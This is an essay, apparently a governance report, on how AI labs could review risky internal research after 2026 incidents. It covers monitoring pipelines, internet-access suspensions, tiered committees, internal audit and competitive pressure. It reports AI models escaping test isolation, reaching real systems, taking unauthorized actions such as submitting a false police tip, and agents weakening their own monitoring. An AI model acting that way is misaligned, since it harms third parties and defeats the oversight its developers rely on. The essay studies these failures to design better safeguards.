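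A reviewer who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random from the 141,006 would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six bad runs. Companies therefore have to search all the records by computer, which produces false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs, staff would have about 1,400 false alarms to check along with the six real cases.

Anthropic reduced this problem in its larger search by using two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, just under 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. This is tiered review applied after the work instead of before it. Claude may have the same blind spots as the models it checks, much as colleagues with the same training do, although the search found all four known intrusions again.

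Both companies have since added faster checks. OpenAI designed its new monitoring tools to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause that activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

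Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour, so an alert after 30 minutes could have come too late for some of the 15 systems. Anthropic's program would have been quicker, but it looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The internet access in the Philadelphia test was intentional, and filling in a form is not an escape, so the program would probably have let the false tip through.

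### What a review beforehand could have caught

It is unclear what review, if any, OpenAI's runs passed before they began. Anthropic's July report lists several precautions that might have prevented its intrusions, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live. It does not mention anyone who had to approve the tests. Anthropic acknowledged that an exercise full of fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. A committee that exempts some types of experiment from review might easily have exempted such a test.

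Even a committee that read the plan would probably have approved it, since everyone involved believed the test machines had no internet connection and the plan would have described them that way. Hendrik Schön's reviewers at Bell Labs similarly read his papers but never saw his apparatus. Someone who tried to open an outside website from a test machine would probably have found the fault within minutes.

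The escape to Hugging Face was harder to foresee because it relied on a flaw that nobody had discovered. But a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. Genetic engineers planned for such a failure in 1975 by using weakened bacteria as well as physical barriers. An AI lab can't easily weaken a model whose full capabilities it wants to measure, but it can put a second barrier around the first and have someone monitor the space between them.

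AISI's test was the easiest to question in advance. The plan gave a model without its hacking safeguards live internet access and an instruction to break into something. A reviewer needed only to ask what would keep the model away from the wrong target. Internet access was defensible because real attackers use it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk. A reviewer could have approved the connection on condition that someone watched each run and could stop it, which would have been a modest requirement for 43 runs.

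In the Philadelphia case, somebody had thought about possible harm. The instructions banned the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive but, according to Anthropic, "did not rule out form submissions". A reviewer would not have predicted a false murder tip but could have predicted that randomly chosen pages would include forms whose submissions people read.

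Another problem was that the instructions listed what the model must not do, so anything the writer forgot to prohibit was allowed. A safer rule would have let the model read any page but submit forms only on copies of websites or on sites whose owners had agreed. NIH similarly puts unlisted experiments in a tier that the local committee at least sees.

### No live internet access for evaluations

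In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic must confirm that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these" before restoring access. General Electric also stopped a whole class of experiments after a scare, but it let the seeding flights resume once the military had taken responsibility for them. Anthropic's condition addresses the danger itself, so the suspension is a genuine safety decision.

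It is also vague, because Anthropic has apparently not said how many bad actions the monitors must catch, or who will judge whether they catch enough. A researcher waiting to restart a project can't tell whether the wait will be two weeks or a year. The company could fix this by planting known bad actions in test runs and announcing what share the monitors must catch.

The suspension is too broad in one way and too narrow in another. It stops a test in which a model looks up train times as well as one in which it tries to break into a server. But it applies only to evaluations, and the October report also described misbehaviour during internal use, when staff have Claude do ordinary work. According to Fortune, Anthropic had separately tightened access to its systems by September and cut off most outgoing internet traffic, which may cover part of the gap.

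Researchers can replace some of the lost testing by running models on saved copies of websites. But copies do not respond as real sites do, and customers will use the released model on the real internet. If the suspension lasts, Anthropic may discover some kinds of misbehaviour only after release, when many more people could be harmed. A tiered rule might avoid this by restoring read-only access to approved sites first, and allowing form submissions and hacking tests only after the monitors have proved reliable.

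### The 14-day wait and the delayed training run

At the end of November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced two more limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He wrote that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

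The two-week wait gives staff time to find problems in a model before it helps build its successor. That is probably long enough for problems that someone actively searches for, but far too short for those that turn up by accident. When Anthropic started looking for intrusions, it found three of the four within a day or so. Nobody was looking for such things in July, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip.

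The rule applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers can presumably use the new model immediately. This sensibly protects work that might reveal a problem, but it also gives researchers a reason to describe their projects as safety work. Some projects are both safety and capabilities research. For example, a better method of catching a model's mistakes may also make the model more useful. Researchers will want to know who will decide how to classify these projects.

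The training delay runs from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

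Outsiders can't check this, but it is plausible. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had already paused some training after the summer's intrusions, so it had no obvious reason to hide a second pause of the same kind. The earlier incidents may still have influenced the higher standard that Amodei says the company now requires. If he is right that nothing had gone wrong, Anthropic did better than General Electric, which grounded its planes only after a snowstorm.

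Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI may advance, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This is presumably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies are not waiting.

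The two judgements are compatible, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead without slowing the whole field much. The forecasters' figure also doesn't measure whether Anthropic used the six weeks for their stated purpose of protecting the model better. The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years and an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

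Amodei thinks the risks depend heavily on how carefully companies build AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. The hacking tests provide some evidence for each of them. Simple care would have prevented the intrusions, as Amodei's view implies. But a company that prides itself on care left the connection open from at least January to July, so a safety plan that depends on operational excellence needs some way to keep working when that excellence is missing.

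### What the limits cost researchers

No researcher at either company appears to have published an account of how these limits hindered their work. Researchers may be reluctant to complain publicly about a safety measure weeks after their employer apologised to a police department or a government. The forecasters' figure of two to three days doesn't show whose projects stalled, because it concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

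The available evidence suggests that reassignment may matter more to researchers than waiting for new models. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, Fortune reported, and Axios reported that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, understood Amodei's essay to mean that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Having to change subject takes away a researcher's strategic autonomy, perhaps for years, while a two-week wait for a new model slightly reduces operational autonomy. Some of the reassigned researchers, however, may have joined Anthropic hoping to work on safety.

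## Comparing the cases: which review designs could suit AI research

The table below compares how the companies and committees reviewed research. "Unclear" means that nobody has published a clear answer.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Time taken | Appeal | Reviewer's independence | What outsiders could see | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell Labs papers | Finished manuscript | Colleagues and managers | Unclear | Unclear | Low | Published papers | Strict in the 1970s; missed Schön's fraud around 2000 |
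| General Electric cloud seeding | Snowstorm and fear of lawsuits | Research director and chief lawyer | About two months | Unclear | Low | Press releases | Flights resumed under the military |
| DuPont toxicology | Suspected hazard | Managers | 17 years from the published dog study to the end of production | None known | Low; managers dismissed the scientist | Some of the findings | Workers stayed exposed until 1955 |
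| IBM's cipher | Discovery of a code-breaking method | IBM, after talks with the NSA | 18 years of secrecy | None known | Low | The cipher, but not its design rules | Strong cipher; weak ones elsewhere |
| NSA's voluntary scheme | Author's choice to submit | Author, after the NSA's advice | Promised to be prompt | Panel of five | Low | Approval rates | Few objections to the papers submitted |
| Xerox's ciphers | Draft sent to outsiders | Executives | Unclear | None known | Low; the NSA was a customer | Conflicting explanations | Leaked paper |
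| Biosafety committees | Published lists of experiments | Local committee, plus NIH for the riskiest work | No wait for exempt or notice-tier work | Unclear | Medium; at least two outsiders | Minutes, since 2025 | No confirmed outbreak, though some committees barely existed |
| Facebook studies | Every study; sensitive ones went to a panel | Research lead, or five experts who all had to agree | Quick for routine tests | Unclear | Low | Procedure, but no figures | Unclear |
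| Google's sensitive topics | Listed subject | Managers, lawyers and publicists | About six weeks from approval to reversal in Gebru's case | None that Gebru could use | Low | Leaked emails | Softer wording, a departure and a protest |
| DeepMind's embargo | "Strategic" paper | Several staff members | Six months | Unclear | Low | Press reports | Late papers, and some apparently never published |
| Microsoft's DNA study | Official's warning | Researchers and their partners | Nearly two years | Not needed | Medium; several organisations took part | Full study, with controlled data | Better screening before publication |
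| OpenAI's economic papers | Unwelcome findings, according to staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Low | Leaks | At least two researchers left |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Mostly a model's capability | Top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic | Varies | None for researchers | Low, with some outside reviewers | Frameworks and redacted reports | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 |
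| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 | Discovery of an intrusion | Unclear | Weeks or months to notice | Unclear | Low | Reports afterwards | Tests reached real systems |

Most of these cases became public because someone was hurt, embarrassed or angry. A manager who quietly talks a colleague out of a reckless experiment leaves no record, so nobody can use the table to work out how often review succeeds.

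In nearly every case, the reviewers worked for, or did business with, someone who wanted a particular answer. Biosafety committees fit this pattern least because they include outsiders. But many of their chairs found the outsiders of little help, so independence isn't enough by itself.

Review also tended to come late. At Bell Labs, IBM, Xerox and Microsoft, it began after researchers had a result, and at General Electric, it began after a snowstorm. Facebook is the clearest exception among the companies, since its review came before the study.

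Researchers could rarely appeal a review decision. The exception was the NSA's voluntary scheme, where researchers had the least need to appeal because they could ignore the agency.

Outsiders often learned what a company had decided but not why. Microsoft's DNA study was an exception despite its long delay, so a long wait is not by itself a sign of bad review.

### Approval by line managers

The simplest design is for the researcher to ask her own manager to review the work. The manager already knows the work and can answer the same day, and the review costs the company almost nothing extra.

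However, the manager usually wants the project to succeed. Hendrik Schön's managers at Bell Labs had doubts about his results in 2001 and promoted them anyway. A manager also sees only one team's work. If one team builds a model with a hidden backdoor and another borrows it to check real software, each manager may approve a request that looks harmless on its own.

Giving the manager formal responsibility for ethics might not help much. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people who do ethics work in technology companies and warned in *Owning Ethics* that the industry's older commitments, including its faith in markets and technical solutions, could absorb the commitment to ethics. Managers can probably review small, easily reversed experiments well enough, but the company needs someone else to review the rest.

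### A tiered committee

An AI lab could copy the biosafety tiers fairly directly. Training a small model on an isolated machine would be exempt. A researcher who deliberately built harmful behaviour into a larger model would file a notice on the day she started. She would need approval before removing the safeguards from the company's best model or giving such a model live internet access.

The approval tier would probably have plenty of work. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

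To see what tiers would save, suppose a lab's researchers propose 1,000 experiments a year. The lab exempts 850, requires notice for 100 and approval for 50. All the figures in this example are invented:

- Twenty of the 1,000 experiments are hazardous.
- Each review takes four hours of committee time, and reviewers catch 90% of the hazardous experiments they read but wrongly stop 5% of the harmless ones.
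- Researchers wait ten working days for approval. Those who file a notice carry on while the committee reads it.
- With careful sorting, 5% of the hazardous experiments end up on the exempt list by mistake. With careless sorting, 25% do.

| | Tiers, careful sorting | Tiers, careless sorting | Review of everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee hours | 600 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Total waiting time (working days) | 500 | 500 | 10,000 |
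| Harmless experiments stopped | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Hazardous experiments nobody reads | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Hazardous experiments missed in total | 2.9 | 6.5 | 2 |

With careful sorting, 19 hazardous experiments reach the committee, which misses 10% of them, or 1.9. Another is on the exempt list and is never reviewed, so 2.9 are missed in total. Reviewing everything would catch about one more hazardous experiment a year, but it would take 3,400 extra hours and add 9,500 days of waiting. The extra reading could also make the reviewers careless. If they caught 80% of hazardous experiments instead of 90%, they would miss four, which is more than with careful sorting.

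With careless sorting, reviewing everything catches 4.5 more, and if one of those might endanger the public, that could easily justify the extra reviewing. But the lab would do better to fix its list. Careful sorting would reduce the number missed from 6.5 to 2.9 with its current reviewers, while perfect reviewers would reduce it only to 5 if the sorting stayed careless.

The table makes the notice tier look better than it is, because the committee reads proposals in that tier only after the work has begun. Work that can do serious damage in its first few days belongs in the approval tier.

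### Internal audit

An internal audit team, as proposed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), would be a better judge of whether the exempt list works than the committee that wrote it.

Internal audit, in Schuett's sense, is a permanent team, independent of the executives, that examines whether a company's ways of managing risk work and reports to the board of directors. Most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. For example, a chief risk officer might report that the risk of a model helping hackers is low, and an auditor might add that the test behind this conclusion was flawed.

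Auditors could look for dangers the company never tested for, or check whether the people who built the model interpreted test results too optimistically. They could also attend meetings to see whether staff take the safety framework seriously. Schuett pointed out that a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong reason to decide the safeguards are adequate. An engineer whose boss had threatened to fire her for speaking up could go to the auditors without taking secrets outside the company. Such a team could have helped Wilhelm Hueper at DuPont, though the board might have ignored it as well.

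Schuett acknowledged that internal auditors annoy people and slow them down, that executives find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but this is weak evidence that audits cause these benefits, since well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit team.

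Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditors can examine a model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way people make decisions about it. Audits of models give the most direct evidence but go out of date quickly and can delay a release. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay relevant longer, but they can give a board false assurance. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known weaknesses unpatched. The paper favours an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because this keeps the company's most sensitive information inside.

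Auditors are too slow to approve individual experiments. Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model appears about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits.

Checking past decisions suits auditors much better. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues for such checks in research on human participants, partly because advance approval had become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers.

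In the example with careless sorting, five hazardous experiments are hidden among the 850 exempt ones. If auditors read 50 at random, they have about a 26% chance of picking at least one of the five. If they read 200, the chance is about 74%. Reading 200 takes 800 hours at four hours each, so the committee and the auditors together take about a third of the time needed to review everything. No researcher has to wait, because the auditors read the records afterwards. They could improve their odds by choosing experiments that used the most capable models instead of sampling at random.

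### Review tied to funding or computing time

A committee can review only the experiments it hears about, and many biosafety committees heard about too few. Stanford University dealt with this problem by withholding grant money until researchers completed a review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues set up this process, called the Ethics and Society Review, and described its first year in *ESR* (2021). The panel considers risks to society, which ordinary research ethics boards leave out.

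A researcher who applies for an AI grant adds a statement, at least a page long, on the risks her project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and on how its design reduces them. The organisers began to require the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. After the funder picks the proposals it likes, at least two professors read each one and rate their concern from one to five. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals, asks some applicants to respond, and makes a recommendation to the funder, which keeps the final decision.

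The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small projects, panel members raised risks the applicants had not mentioned.

Lead researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their design. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One said the team might reorganise all its work around privacy. Another complained that the last round of questions had felt like "busy work".

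These results show that researchers will tolerate such a review, but not that it prevents harm. The study had no comparison group and no record of the researchers' earlier views, and a few had applied because they liked the idea of the review. Some of the remedies were also mild. One team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, and an oppressive employer could use them to monitor staff. The panel accepted the project after the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, but such an employer could ignore the explanation.

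A later, more encouraging case suggests that a good form can alert researchers to a danger they have missed. In *response nsf rfi research ethics*, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, told the US National Science Foundation about researchers who planned to predict which chemicals are toxic. The examples on the form made them realise that their tool could help someone design poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than they had offered, and the case led it to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

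By then the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, and misuse was a concern in 61% of the institute's projects. Asking whether someone could misuse the work is therefore a poor way to sort proposals, because most would need a full review. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could filter out about half the proposals before the professors saw them. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a similar system already used in the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme. Applicants completed a checklist, staff at one funding body pre-screened the proposals with no immediate issues, and outside experts screened those that needed it.

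Bernstein and colleagues suggested that a company could make other resources, such as permission to hire, conditional on review. Computing time is an obvious choice for a frontier AI lab, but experiments that use little of it can also do harm, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. A lab should therefore also require review when researchers ask for a model without safeguards, direct access to a model's weights or a live internet connection.

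Bernstein and colleagues argue that Stanford's panel doesn't threaten academic freedom because professors it turns down can look for money elsewhere. An employee of an AI lab can't get the company's best model from anyone else. A refusal ends her project, so she has a much stronger claim to an appeal than a professor does.

A lab could combine these designs. Its system for requesting computing time and access could send risky experiments to a tiered committee and leave the rest to managers, while auditors checked that experiments were sorted correctly.

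### Does the comparison with biology hold?

NIH can put microbes into four risk groups because doctors know what diseases they cause. AI companies have no agreed classes of hazard, and Schuett judged their risk assessment methods much less sophisticated than those in nuclear power or aviation. But the biologists of the 1970s were mostly guessing too, and they began by pausing only two types of experiment. An AI lab could start with a similarly short list of research activities, such as removing safeguards, without settling how dangerous each model is. Stix and colleagues similarly recommended tiers of access to the most advanced internal models. A short list will leave things out, so researchers should at least have to give notice of any unfamiliar kind of experiment.

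Models can also develop abilities during training that nobody predicted, whereas a student's glowing bacteria are unlikely to turn dangerous halfway through an experiment. The best answer is to approve long training runs in stages. A committee could allow training up to a set amount of computing, require tests at that point, and state beforehand which results would end the run. This works only if the tests detect new abilities. Schuett warned that such tests would become less reliable if models learned to recognise them, and models have since begun to do so.

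In both fields, reviewers should do most of their work before a model or microbe leaves the lab, because it may be impossible to recall afterwards. A model is much easier to copy than a microbe, which needs a laboratory to grow in and someone to carry it. This difference matters less in the worst accidents, where an escaped virus copies itself. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, which gives AI labs an advantage, but it may not last long. Schuett reported that other developers often reproduced or improved on popular models within one to two years.

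Speed is the hardest problem. If AI agents proposed 1,000 experiments a day instead of 1,000 a year, the committee in the example would need 600 hours of reviewing a day, or 75 people working full-time. The committee would have to approve limits instead of individual experiments. Agents could run any experiment on isolated machines, using weaker models and a fixed amount of computing, and a person would have to approve anything beyond that. OpenAI's agents have taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, so the lab should enforce these limits through the agents' access rights, not just through instructions. People would still have to revise the limits often, because a model that counts as weak today may be much more capable after a few weeks of work by other agents.

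### Can internal review survive competition?

None of these designs will work if the company overrules its reviewers whenever a refusal becomes expensive. Anthropic named the people who can pause a release in its filing to go public. Sharma (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust, and that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The second conclusion was at least partly too pessimistic, since the company delayed a training run a month later.

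Some former insiders think any internal check will fail under competitive pressure. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, told the United Nations in September that AI companies admit the risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). On 8 October, in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers to resign. He argued that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. Chief executives face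 pressure from shareholders and rivals, and each company claims it must win because the others would behave worse. Bengio rejected that claim and doubted governments would act in time. On this view, a researcher who stays to make her project safer is still helping a company that is not ready to build such systems.

Bengio granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. The letter was also partly an invitation to work at organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. He therefore has an interest in the answer, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

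OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers supports some of Bengio's pessimism. In an October letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said they had followed the company's working norms, and that if normal conduct could suddenly get people dismissed, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is". Their account is disputed, but whether or not it is accurate, a reviewer who doesn't know what could get her fired will probably object less often.

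The three researchers wanted OpenAI to protect open disagreement and work with outside experts, because safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They did not ask their colleagues to leave. Staff may have more room to speak at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, key staff who remained publicly endorsed the warning that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

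Competition gives a company little reason to skip routine reviews. In the worked example, they take about a third of one person's working year and delay the average experiment by half a day. But a company is most likely to overrule its review committee when the committee wants to stop something valuable, such as an experiment that could put the company months ahead.

A law that applied to every company would help with those cases. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that labs should release the model to the public during the wait. Outsiders could then find faults that the company's reviewers had missed or ignored. But a model with dangerous hacking abilities should stay inside the company until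 its safeguards work.

In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) argued that AI safety needs both people who work with the companies and people who pressure them from outside. Douglas thinks too many currently choose the inside, partly because junior researchers are wary of criticising the labs. This argument is more convincing than a general call to leave, because if every cautious researcher resigned, the remaining staff would still run the experiments and the review committee would lose the members most likely to object. But a safety researcher whose advice never changes anything could probably do more good at an outside organisation like METR. Before deciding, she could count the experiments she stopped or made safer over the past year.
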